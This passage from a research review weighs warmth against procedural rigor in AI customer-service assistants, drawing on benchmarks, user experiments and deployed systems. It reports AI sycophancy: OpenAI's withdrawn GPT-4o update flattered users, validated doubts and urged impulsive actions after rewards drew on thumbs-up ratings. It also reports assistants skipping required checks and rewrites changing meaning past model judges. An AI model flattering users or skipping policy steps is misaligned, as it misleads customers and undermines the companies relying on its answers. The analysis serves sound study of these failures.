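GPT-4o mini with step-by-step control outscored the stronger GPT-4o without it. The control narrowed the gap between the models, but GPT-4o was still better when both had it.

For the two OpenAI models, nearly all the benefit of the dynamic design came when a tool failed or the customer lacked some information. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.511 with the static design to 0.857 with the dynamic one when a tool failed, and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer lacked information. When the customer had all the necessary information and the tools worked, it scored 0.871 with the static design and 0.873 with the dynamic one. The static assistant often carried on after a failed check instead of stopping as the dynamic one did.

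The dynamic design depends on an accurate map of the procedure. If the map leaves out a legitimate exception, the program will enforce the mistake every time.

### Does this free the model to attend to tone?

A model that no longer has to track a long procedure might write kinder messages, but no published study seems to have measured this. *Beyond IVR* reports that the simulated conversations met 82.33% of a machine judge's conversational criteria, which include a kind and empathetic tone. That figure combines conversations from both designs and also covers clarity and brevity, so it can't show whether either design was warmer.

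In one pair of replies, however, the friendlier reply broke the procedure that the plainer one followed. A customer didn't have her customer ID, which the procedure required. GPT-4o with the static design replied, "No problem at all! We can move on to other tasks." GPT-4o mini with the dynamic design replied that it couldn't continue without the ID. This is a single example with two different models, so it is weak evidence about the designs in general, but it does suggest that step-by-step control won't produce warmth by itself.

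The closest measurement is from Ng and colleagues. Their written procedures raised scores for personal treatment, but the procedures were in the prompt and may have included advice on tone. A direct test would run one model under both designs on the same cases, then have people compare the warmth of messages that carried out the same correct step.

### Delay, computation and lost instructions

A single-stage assistant can display its reply as it writes, but a two-stage assistant shows the customer nothing until it has finished the draft and started the rewrite. Kim and colleagues' system runs three prompts before the tone stage, and each one takes time and computation. Skipping the tone stage for routine questions would reduce both.

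Controlling the procedure with an ordinary program saves a model call each time the system selects the next step. JourneyBench's developers use this approach for more than 6,000 phone calls a day. They left out designs in which the model plans explicitly before it acts because the delay would be too long for live customers.

A second stage can also fail to follow instructions that the first would have followed. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) compared direct writing with a describe-then-rewrite method in a 4-billion-parameter model. With the rewriting step, compliance fell from 89.5% to 63.5% for the required format and from 67.1% to 54.0% for the length limit. The rewriting stage received only the first description and not the image, much as a tone stage might receive the draft and not the company's policy.

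### When a refusal starts to sound like a promise

The most serious risk in a refund case is a small change in what the customer is promised. "A supervisor can review the case" might become "A supervisor will sort this out for you." The shop's records would still be correct, but the customer could reasonably expect to get her $80 back.

Telling a model to limit its edits may not keep it from changing the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays and found large shifts in meaning even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged them to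 change more than the grammar.

A company could have another model check the rewrite against the draft, but such checks can fail when the wording has changed a lot. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, took 80 short passages and made one sentence in each stronger or more precise, for example by turning "may" into "will" or "often" into "always." Four models then judged whether the meaning was the same. A second version kept the altered sentence but reworded the rest of the passage. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change.

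| Judge | Altered sentence only | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The judges sometimes noticed the change. DeepSeek called the move from "often" to "always" minor in one passage and approved it. The checklist, which told judges to look for changes in certainty, frequency, scope and similar features, removed most of the errors.

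These passages weren't customer messages, and Kaliutau introduced the changes deliberately, so the figures don't show how often a tone stage would make such changes. The experiment also doesn't show how often the checklist would reject a harmless rewrite, which matters for a system that rewords almost every message.

Without a machine judge, a program can check that amounts and dates match the draft, and the system can copy the sentence containing the decision word for word. The surrounding text can still undermine that decision, as in "I can't refund the boots, but don't worry, you won't be out of pocket."

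*Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a stricter system for writing brand content. Before each revision, the system records which information must stay the same, and it returns to an earlier stage if a request would change the task itself. A shop could apply the same rule when a customer disputes the delivery date, by checking the order again instead of softening the wording. If a rewritten message fails the check, the shop can still send the plain draft, which is less warm but still correct.

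## Experiments on how people perceive warm and competent assistants

People trust an assistant mainly when it seems competent. Warmth also raises trust, but by less, and apparently does so whether or not the assistant is right. This is a problem in customer service, where the customer often can't tell if the assistant followed the company's rules.

In these experiments, researchers varied an assistant's style and had people use it or judge its messages. The participants could report what they felt, unlike the simulated customers in the benchmarks. But most had little at stake, and some only imagined having a problem.

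### Varying warmth and competence separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, gave 58 people nine versions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0. Prompts set its warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, and the nine versions covered every combination. Each participant sent each version two queries about an assigned topic, such as biology or relationships, then rated it on 7-point scales.

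The table shows the average change in each rating between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Rating | Raising warmth | Raising competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +1.68 | +0.45 |
| Understanding the user's perspective | +1.33 | +1.02 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | No significant change |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
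| Frustration | −0.74 | −2.16 |

Competence had almost four times as much effect on trust as warmth did. Competence also increased how warm the chatbot seemed, about twice as much as warmth increased how competent it seemed. A company that wants its assistant to sound kinder may therefore achieve part of that by making it more competent.

These figures allow a rough test of the conjecture in *SAGE* that human-like interaction can make up for small procedural slips. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth on trust depended on competence, so the two effects can be added. Going from maximal to minimal competence lowered trust by 2.31 points, and going from minimal to maximal warmth raised it by 0.60, or 26% of the loss. By the same calculation, warmth offset 18% of the loss in usefulness and 34% of the increase in frustration.

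Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points, which was almost all of the total gain. Raising it further to maximal made no significant difference. A company may therefore gain more from making a cold assistant moderately warm than from adding warmth beyond that.

Kadambi and colleagues also found that warmth reduced frustration on average, and that its effect on how human the chatbot seemed didn't vary significantly with competence. These results give little support to their warning that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human and more frustrating.

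The larger limitation is that the incompetence was obvious to participants, who rated the least competent versions almost 3 points lower for competence. An assistant that counts the 30 days from the wrong date can still sound entirely competent, and this experiment provides little evidence about how customers react to errors they can't see.

### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Another 57 people in the same study used versions that differed in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what the user thinks or feels, and affective empathy means expressing the same feeling. In the boots case, "I can see how a hospital stay pushed the return out of your mind" is closer to cognitive empathy, and "I'm heartbroken for you" is closer to affective empathy.

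Raising a chatbot's cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased trust by 0.50 points, usefulness by 0.87 and perceived competence by 0.80. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem 1.31 points warmer and 0.49 points more human, but had no significant effect on trust, usefulness or perceived competence. A service assistant may therefore seem more trustworthy, useful and competent if it shows that it understands a customer's situation than if it claims to share the customer's distress.

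However, the prompts for cognitive empathy may also have made the content of the replies more useful, so participants may have been responding to more than empathy. The prompts raised ratings of how well the chatbot understood participants' perspective by only 0.31 points, much less than they raised perceived competence.

### A friendly guide and a direct one

The task in the map experiment by Derner and colleagues had a right answer. They recruited 470 people in the United States through an online panel. To find the embassy, 155 people used the friendly chatbot and 157 used the direct one, with an eight-minute limit. The other 158 followed written instructions one step at a time, without a chatbot.

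About 76% of people who used the friendly chatbot found the right building, compared with 62% of those who used the direct one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 24 percentage points. The friendly chatbot also scored higher on communication satisfaction, averaging 101.9 against 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133. The averages differed by 0.36 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a small to moderate effect. Style made no significant difference to how natural or helpful people found the chatbot, or to whether they would rather have asked a human.

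Friendliness didn't hurt performance here, but it may not have caused the improvement. The friendly chatbot also repeated its instructions when a user seemed confused, which a brusque assistant could do just as well. Users sent about as many messages to each version, so there is little sign that encouragement kept them trying longer.

Satisfaction was a poor indicator of success. Participants did not learn whether they had picked the right building. After adjusting for style and other factors, those who had found the embassy were only 2.3 points more satisfied than those who hadn't, and the difference wasn't significant. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to succeed.

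The people with written instructions did best. Derner and colleagues suggest that writing questions and reading the replies isn't worth the effort for a simple task. For a task like printing a return label, a good help page might work better than either a warm or a cold assistant.

### An IT assistant that responds to mood

Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, ran a pilot closer to customer service. They gave 30 friends and relatives an invented computer problem, such as Word crashing on opening, and an invented mood, such as exhaustion after a rough day. A program estimated the sentiment of each message, and one version of a GPT-3.5 chatbot adjusted its tone to match. The other had instructions to stay stoic and stick to the problem.

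| Rating out of 5 | Emotion-sensitive | Stoic |
|---|---|---|
| Can handle complex queries | 4.29 | 3.50 |
| Has the necessary knowledge | 4.36 | 3.44 |
| I trust it to help me | 4.14 | 3.13 |
| I would use it again | 4.36 | 3.31 |
| Is supportive and understanding | 4.21 | 3.31 |

The gap in trust is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of tone. It is probably an overestimate, because a study this small can detect only large effects and tends to exaggerate the ones it finds. The comparison chatbot was also stoic, so people may have marked it down for coldness more than they rewarded the warm one for warmth. That would fit the finding that most of the benefit comes from the first increase above minimal warmth.

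Overall, 67% of participants considered their problem solved, with no significant difference between the versions, so the extra trust didn't reflect better results as participants saw them. But the copy of Word was imaginary and participants couldn't try the suggested fix, so "solved" can only mean that the advice sounded right to them.

Both chatbots in Brun and colleagues' study improved people's mood, with negative feelings falling from 2.49 to 1.90 on a 5-point scale. The emotion-sensitive version had no detectable advantage, but with groups of 14 and 16 people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest one.

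### Apologies and solutions after a failure

An experiment with four groups of customers could test whether warmth makes up for failing to solve a customer's problem. Two groups would get a warm reply and two a cold one, and in each pair the assistant would solve the problem for only one group. Marketing researchers have run related experiments on service failures, but the closest ones mostly vary what a chatbot says after a failure and not whether it solves the problem.

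Three experiments in *Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution?* (2023) compared two messages that a chatbot might send after failing, one asking the customer for understanding and the other suggesting a solution. Customers judged the chatbot warmer after the appeal for understanding and more competent after the suggested solution. Which message worked better depended on whom customers blamed and how often the chatbot had failed.

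The effect of sympathy also depends on what it is about. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* distinguishes customers upset about a product or service from those upset with the chatbot. In laboratory experiments, empathy about a problem with the product or service improved evaluations by making the chatbot seem warmer, though no more competent. Empathy about the chatbot's failure made it seem less competent and lowered evaluations. "I'm sorry the boots leaked" may help, while "I know it's frustrating that I keep misunderstanding you" draws attention to the misunderstanding. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

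An older result points the other way. The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes an online survey by Lee and colleagues about a robot's response to a failure. The robot seemed more competent when it apologized, but not when it offered compensation or a choice of options. An apology may work differently from empathy because it accepts responsibility, but the two studies also used different machines, failures and settings.

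Lee and colleagues found that compensation improved satisfaction with the service the most, but an apology or a choice of options did more to increase people's willingness to use it again. If this holds for chatbots, a goodwill voucher could produce a good survey score without bringing the customer back.

More recent work still concentrates on presentation. In *The Effects of Chatbot Recovery Strategies and Anthropomorphic Image Type*, Wang, Xu and Wu (2026) tested every combination of an emotional or informational message with a warm or competent image of the chatbot. This can show which message suits which image, but not how much an unsolved problem harms a company when its chatbot responds kindly.

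### Warm delivery of wrong answers

The best test of warmth and hidden errors comes from a study of information search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second for plant biodiversity. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The rest got the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

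Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = .030). Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 80%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize this effect on wrong answers, but warmth had almost as large an effect on right answers, multiplying the odds of agreement by 1.9, just short of statistical significance (*p* = .057). The data fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong, and does harm when it is wrong. They don't show that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones.

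Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, even though agreement rose. Each question had two other wrong options, so some people may have moved from one of those to the chatbot's wrong answer, which would not have lowered their accuracy. The result is also too imprecise to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

Warmth didn't noticeably change whether people checked the answers, either. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 participants visiting an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never doing so. People who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Customers who already trust an assistant may be the most exposed to its confident mistakes, whatever its tone.

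Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), found that people trusted false health information more when the AI assistant giving it was highly conversational. In their preregistered experiment, 477 people each asked a health assistant a question, and it always answered falsely. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, cites one false answer, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

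Liao and Sundar trace this to the "negative machine heuristic", a habit of assuming that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Conversational replies made people less likely to assume this about the assistant, so they were less wary of it. However, a reply can feel conversational because it closely fits the question, even if it isn't warm. Because every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether the style would have raised trust in true answers just as much.

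The experiment also tested ways to get people to check. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button, some could choose to click it, and some had no button. The warning alone didn't reduce trust, but using the button did. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with the optional button used it. These people may have been more skeptical to begin with, so the group required to click provides better evidence of how checking affects trust.

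### Rating AI empathy higher but choosing a person

Customers may also care whether kindness comes from a human or an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose which of the two would respond to an upsetting or happy situation. The human and AI labels were always truthful, and the AI was GPT-4o. In the first three studies, participants imagined the situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

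| Study | Situation | People choosing | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Imagined | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Their own | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings are for empathy, except in the first study, which combined empathy with feelings such as being comforted. People preferred the source whose replies they rated lower, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox.

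Both effects in the paradox are fairly modest. Random choice would give 50%, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. In the first two studies, the AI had a large lead over replies written by undergraduate research assistants. That lead shrank to 0.18 points when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from others whose writing had already been rated highly.

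The ratings also involve some self-selection, because people rated the AI only on situations they chose to bring to it. In the fourth study, someone might have asked a human about a divorce and the AI about a bad day at work, which is easier to answer well.

Participants rated a reply as more empathetic when it seemed to have taken more effort, and they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues aren't sure whether participants believed this or were answering as if the AI were human.

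The participants in these studies were not seeking refunds. A customer who asks for a human may be hoping for someone with the authority to make an exception, which is unrelated to empathy. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, as would be the case for a complaint made at 3 a.m.

### One poor reply in real use

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) studied 109 employees of a large technology company who asked AI assistants for help with their own writing, work problems and personal troubles. The employees had 695 conversations over about four weeks. Each person used one of four assistants, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now very old models. After each conversation, users rated every reply on seven aspects of empathy, including whether it recognized their feelings, understood their goals and suited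 their situation.

Users rated overall empathy much lower (*d* = 1.14) when a conversation contained even one reply they rated poor on any aspect. Adjusted for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics, the difference was 0.66 points on a 5-point scale. Users aged 26 to 55 were also less willing to use the assistant again for the same task after these conversations, by 0.86 to 0.97 points.

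The study doesn't establish that one bad reply drives customers away. Suh and colleagues didn't insert the poor replies, so harder problems could have produced both a poor reply and a disappointed user. Participants also rated the individual replies after the conversation ended, so someone already annoyed may have marked earlier replies down. They only said whether they would be willing to return, and the study required them to keep using the same assistant anyway.

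Replies considered "poor" were often not cold. One user asked for specific guidance on preparing for a week-long backpacking trip and needed four rounds of feedback to get a detailed plan. The user saw this as a failure of understanding, though a service benchmark might well have classified it as a procedural failure. Overall empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with whether users felt the task had succeeded, which suggests that people separate kindness from usefulness less neatly than researchers do.

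In the study's one real experiment on warmth, the researchers assigned assistants at random, including a version of GPT-4 with an additional prompt for empathy. After adjustment, users rated this version 0.35 points higher for empathy than plain GPT-4. A prompt can therefore make an assistant seem more empathetic to people doing their own tasks, as well as to a machine judge.

Machine judges seem to predict users' empathy ratings badly. GPT-4o tried to guess the user's rating on the 5-point scale for 672 of the conversations. It was right 48.7% of the time, while always guessing "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time. Its scores still carried some information, since their rank correlation with the users' own was 0.37. Users also didn't rate longer replies as more empathetic, whereas longer messages generally had higher chat scores in *SAGE*.

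### When warmth helps, sounds hollow or hides an error

Warmth seems to help most when the customer has a personal reason to be upset and the assistant then does something useful. Before each conversation, users in *SENSE-7* rated how much empathy they wanted on a 3-point scale. Compared with an information task, they wanted 0.68 points more for a personal issue and 0.41 more for a problem at work. One anxious user praised a reply that acknowledged the feeling and then gave practical advice. The customer with the late boots would probably welcome a sentence about her father, while someone who only wants a tracking number may not need one.

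Sympathy seems insincere when the assistant's behavior contradicts it. Another user in the same study, worried about several projects at once, received seven suggestions and replied that the list was overwhelming. The assistant apologized for being overwhelming and sent three more, and the user called the empathy superficial. A third user, distraught about suing a sister, got a message that began with "I'm really sorry" and then said the assistant couldn't help. A kinder opening wouldn't have fixed either reply, because the overwhelmed user needed the assistant to stop giving advice and the user suing a sister needed it to offer some.

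Errors are most likely to stay hidden when the answer sounds plausible and the customer can't easily check it. Suppose the boots customer asks for a refund on day 28, and the assistant miscounts and refuses with great sympathy. The experiments with wrong answers suggest she would be somewhat more likely to accept this than a curt refusal. No published experiment seems to have tested this with real customers. A shop can reduce the risk by having the assistant state the delivery date and the 30-day rule in every refusal, so that customers can count the days themselves.

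## Evidence from deployed assistants and service operations

Deployed assistants reach far more people than any experiment, but companies rarely change one thing at a time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. Less than four months later, OpenAI made its next major model warmer after users complained that the model was cold. Users evidently notice a change of tone within days, but their approval is a poor measure of whether the answers are sound. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot with no company procedure to follow, so these episodes are better evidence about warmth and sycophancy than about procedural rigor.

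### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong and changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

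OpenAI traces the model's sycophancy to how it rewarded the model in reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

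A shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the update with those of other users. The results mostly looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

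OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but the rule did little good without a test for the behavior. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

A shop could easily repeat the mistake by choosing between two assistants on thumbs-up ratings alone, because customers would probably give higher ratings to the one that refunds late returns.

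OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior or personality, even when A/B test results look good.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe its standard style as clear, neutral and adaptable. Users could also pick one of four personalities, including a warm "Listener" and an emotionless "Robot."

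Users quickly complained about GPT-5. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reported that many found its answers shorter and less engaging. Users also complained that the model was slower and allowed fewer prompts. On August 12, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to all paying users. In a post quoted by 9to5Mac, chief executive Sam Altman promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o's.

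OpenAI introduced the warmer default on August 15 and described the change as small acknowledgments, such as "Good question," or a brief recognition of the user's circumstances. Recognizing someone's circumstances is close to empathy, but "Good question" is praise that the question may not deserve. OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests, though the log gives no figures.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported complaints about the warmer version too. The volume of complaints can't show which tone most users preferred, because people who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and those who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post.

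Even the complaints about coldness may not all have been about tone. The GPT-5 launch also changed the length of answers, their speed and the usage limits, and it removed older models that people relied on. OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth, and some needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model. The second group could have been just as angry if GPT-5 had been as warm as GPT-4o.

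### How many people wanted GPT-4o?

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. Some of them argued that GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, still didn't connect with them as GPT-4o had.

The 0.1% figure probably understates the demand for GPT-4o's style. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the figure counts everyone, most of those counted may have been unable to choose GPT-4o. Those who could choose it had to switch away from the default. By then OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer, which may have satisfied many who had complained in August.

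But the figure does show that a vocal reaction can be very unrepresentative of typical use. A company that hears from a few hundred angry customers after changing its assistant's tone should check how its other customers behave before reversing the change.

### Tone changes from October 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone over the next year and gave users more control over it. The table lists the main changes in its release notes.

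| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant gets better at recognizing and supporting users in distress |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer by default, with new style presets such as Professional, Candid and Quirky |
| December 19, 2025 | Users can turn warmth, enthusiasm and emojis up or down separately |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured and grounded |
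| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant has fewer caveats and dead ends |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant is more accurate and direct, with fewer unnecessary emojis |
| June 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant adapts more when users push back on an answer |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 adds visuals and interactive elements to its answers |

OpenAI's changes have not consistently made its assistants warmer. The company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. GPT-5.5 Instant was more accurate and used less decoration than its predecessor, but OpenAI had replaced the whole model, so this doesn't show that using fewer emojis improved accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes in tone can trigger a backlash.

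The October 2025 update is relevant to whether reasoning makes a model cold. Before the update, OpenAI had been sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which suggests it didn't think those models handled feelings badly. After the update, it reported that GPT-5 Instant did just as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work involving more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the desired behavior by 65% to 80%. The desired behavior included responding with care and guiding people toward real-world support, so OpenAI was trying to improve tone and a required step together. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI measured its own model, and the figure doesn't show how much each part improved.

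Later that month, OpenAI also expanded its Model Spec with new examples of how to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The June 2026 change is harder to judge. Changing approach when a user objects is helpful if the user has clarified the request, but it could become sycophancy if the user is wrong.

### Warmer and better at following instructions

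OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) is the clearest case of a company claiming progress on both warmth and rigor. It presents GPT-5.1 Instant as warmer, more intelligent and better at following instructions. In one example, a user asks for replies of exactly six words and then for a place to visit in the summer. GPT-5 starts with a six-word question but adds several more sentences, while GPT-5.1 Instant keeps to six words throughout.

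The release is weak evidence against the idea that making a model warmer must make it worse at following instructions. OpenAI chose the example, and following a format is much simpler than applying a refund policy. The new model may also have improved for many reasons, and could perhaps have followed instructions even better without the added warmth.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows a possible drawback of warmth. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people probably didn't, and suggests keeping a stain remover and a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI describes as warmer and more empathetic, says without qualification that they didn't, and leaves out the practical suggestions.

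Neither model could know what the colleagues thought. The warmer reply may be more comforting, but it sounds more certain than the facts justify. That hardly matters when the subject is a spilled coffee, but it could when an assistant refuses a refund. One pair of replies can't show whether GPT-5.1 does this often.

### Controllers and Empathizers

People who argue that customers want solutions and not sympathy often cite a study of human service staff, published in *Harvard Business Review* as *Kick-Ass Customer Service*. Dixon, Ponomareff and colleagues (2017), then at the business advisory firm CEB, sorted 1,440 representatives from many industries and countries into seven personality profiles.

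The main outcome was how little effort the customer had to make. The researchers also included other measures of quality, such as customer satisfaction, and measures of productivity, such as average time per contact. The table gives the top six profiles.

| Rank | Profile | Typical behavior | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | Directs the conversation and shows expertise | 15% |
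| 2 | Rock | Stays calm and doesn't take difficult calls personally | 12% |
| 3 | Accommodator | Compromises and readily offers discounts and refunds | 11% |
| 4 | Empathizer | Listens sympathetically and tries to understand motives | 32% |
| 5 | Hard Worker | Follows rules and procedures | 20% |
| 6 | Innovator | Looks for ways to improve procedures | 9% |

Controllers came first, yet only 2% of managers said they would hire them ahead of the other types, compared with 42% for Empathizers. The article doesn't report the size of the gaps between profiles. *7 Customer Service Personality Types* (Bryan, 2018), written for the research firm Gartner, puts Controllers 10% above the average representative but gives no figure for Empathizers.

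Controllers tend to avoid scripts and skip troubleshooting steps that the customer has already tried, so their strong performance does not show that procedure matters more than warmth. The profile closest to procedural rigor is the Hard Worker, who ranked just below the Empathizer. Dixon and colleagues also found in interviews that Controllers were "quite empathetic" and showed it by fixing the problem.

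The results therefore favor taking charge over both sympathetic listening and strict rule-following. In the boots case, a Controller might open with "Your return window closed on Tuesday, so I'm sending this to a supervisor now." This reply follows the rule and spares the customer a decision, although it would be better if it also mentioned her father.

The study also can't show that taking charge caused the better results, because personalities weren't assigned at random. Controllers may have worked for different companies or handled different kinds of problems. Accommodators may have placed third partly because they were generous with refunds, which tend to please customers whether or not the rules allow them.

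### Do the results carry over to machines?

Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters*, a blog post for companies that use AI agents in contact centers, argues that the study applies to them. It proposes that an assistant could act like a Controller for a simple technical problem and switch to acting like an Empathizer when a customer shares bad news. The idea is sensible, but the post doesn't test it.

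The post also overstates the study's scope. It describes the research as covering more than 1,400 representatives and 100,000 customers, as if the customers had rated those representatives, but the customers come from separate CEB data in a sidebar. Those data show that service contacts are four times as likely to make people disloyal as loyal, which the post misreports as effort predicting disloyalty four times as well as satisfaction does. The post also credits Controllers with better first-contact resolution, which the original article doesn't report.

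Dixon and colleagues found that 81% of customers try to solve a problem themselves before contacting a person. This part of the argument probably carries over to language-model assistants, because someone who has already searched the help pages will want a clear next step from a machine as much as from a human. The laboratory results in which competence raised trust more than warmth are consistent with this.

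The Controller's freedom to skip steps is riskier to copy. An experienced person can often tell that a customer has already installed the latest software, and can save time by skipping that step. But the company needs an identity check before a refund, even when the customer finds it pointless. An assistant that has learned only to be decisive may not distinguish between these steps.

The study also couldn't separate a person's manner from their judgment, because each person brings both. A company can ask the same model for a brisk or a gentle reply while an ordinary program decides what happens to the money, so it doesn't have to choose one of seven personalities.

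### A bank's assistant for customers in distress

Atreya and colleagues tested a NatWest assistant whose users may have just lost money, so it has to handle both procedure and feelings carefully. It asks questions over several turns, summarizes the main facts and labels the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. The label determines which specialist team takes over.

The bank put its policies into a prompt for existing models instead of training its own. The prompt has separate parts for the assistant's role, standards of behavior, order of questions and list of prohibitions. The instructions on behavior cover respect and factual accuracy, while the workflow sets out the investigation. The same model therefore follows separate instructions for tone and procedure.

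A second agent monitors for conversations that the assistant shouldn't continue. If a customer shows signs of vulnerability or wants to stop, the agent directs them to a more suitable channel, such as a phone line to a specialist team. The design doesn't rely on warm wording alone for the most distressed customers. Additional filters block harmful or manipulative messages and check the assistant's replies for invented information.

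Atreya and colleagues describe the assistant as deployed, but the results they report all come from tests:

| What they measured | Who took the customer's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Simulated customers in about 3,000 cases | 20.0% to 30.6% better than the old phone menu, depending on the model |
| Correct labels | The bank's experts | 16.0% better than the old system |
| Compliance, satisfaction and accurate summaries | The bank's experts | Above a threshold of 75–80% |
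| Hand-offs to another channel | Test phrases | Precision and recall above 90% |

Precision here is the share of hand-offs that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary hand-offs that the system made.

The researchers built the simulated customers from transcripts of real phone calls and matched them with past cases. This makes the problems realistic, but a simulated victim can't report whether a question felt like an accusation. The satisfaction scores come from the bank's experts, who had no savings at stake.

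The largest gain with simulated customers was GPT-5's 30.6%, almost twice the gain in the experts' tests. The simulated customers may have been easier to question than people. The experts may also have tested earlier versions, since the team used their comments to improve the assistant.

Atreya and colleagues don't give the old system's accuracy, so the gains are hard to interpret. If the phone menu had labeled 60% of cases correctly, a relative improvement of 30.6% would raise that to about 78%, and an increase of 30.6 percentage points would raise it to about 91%.

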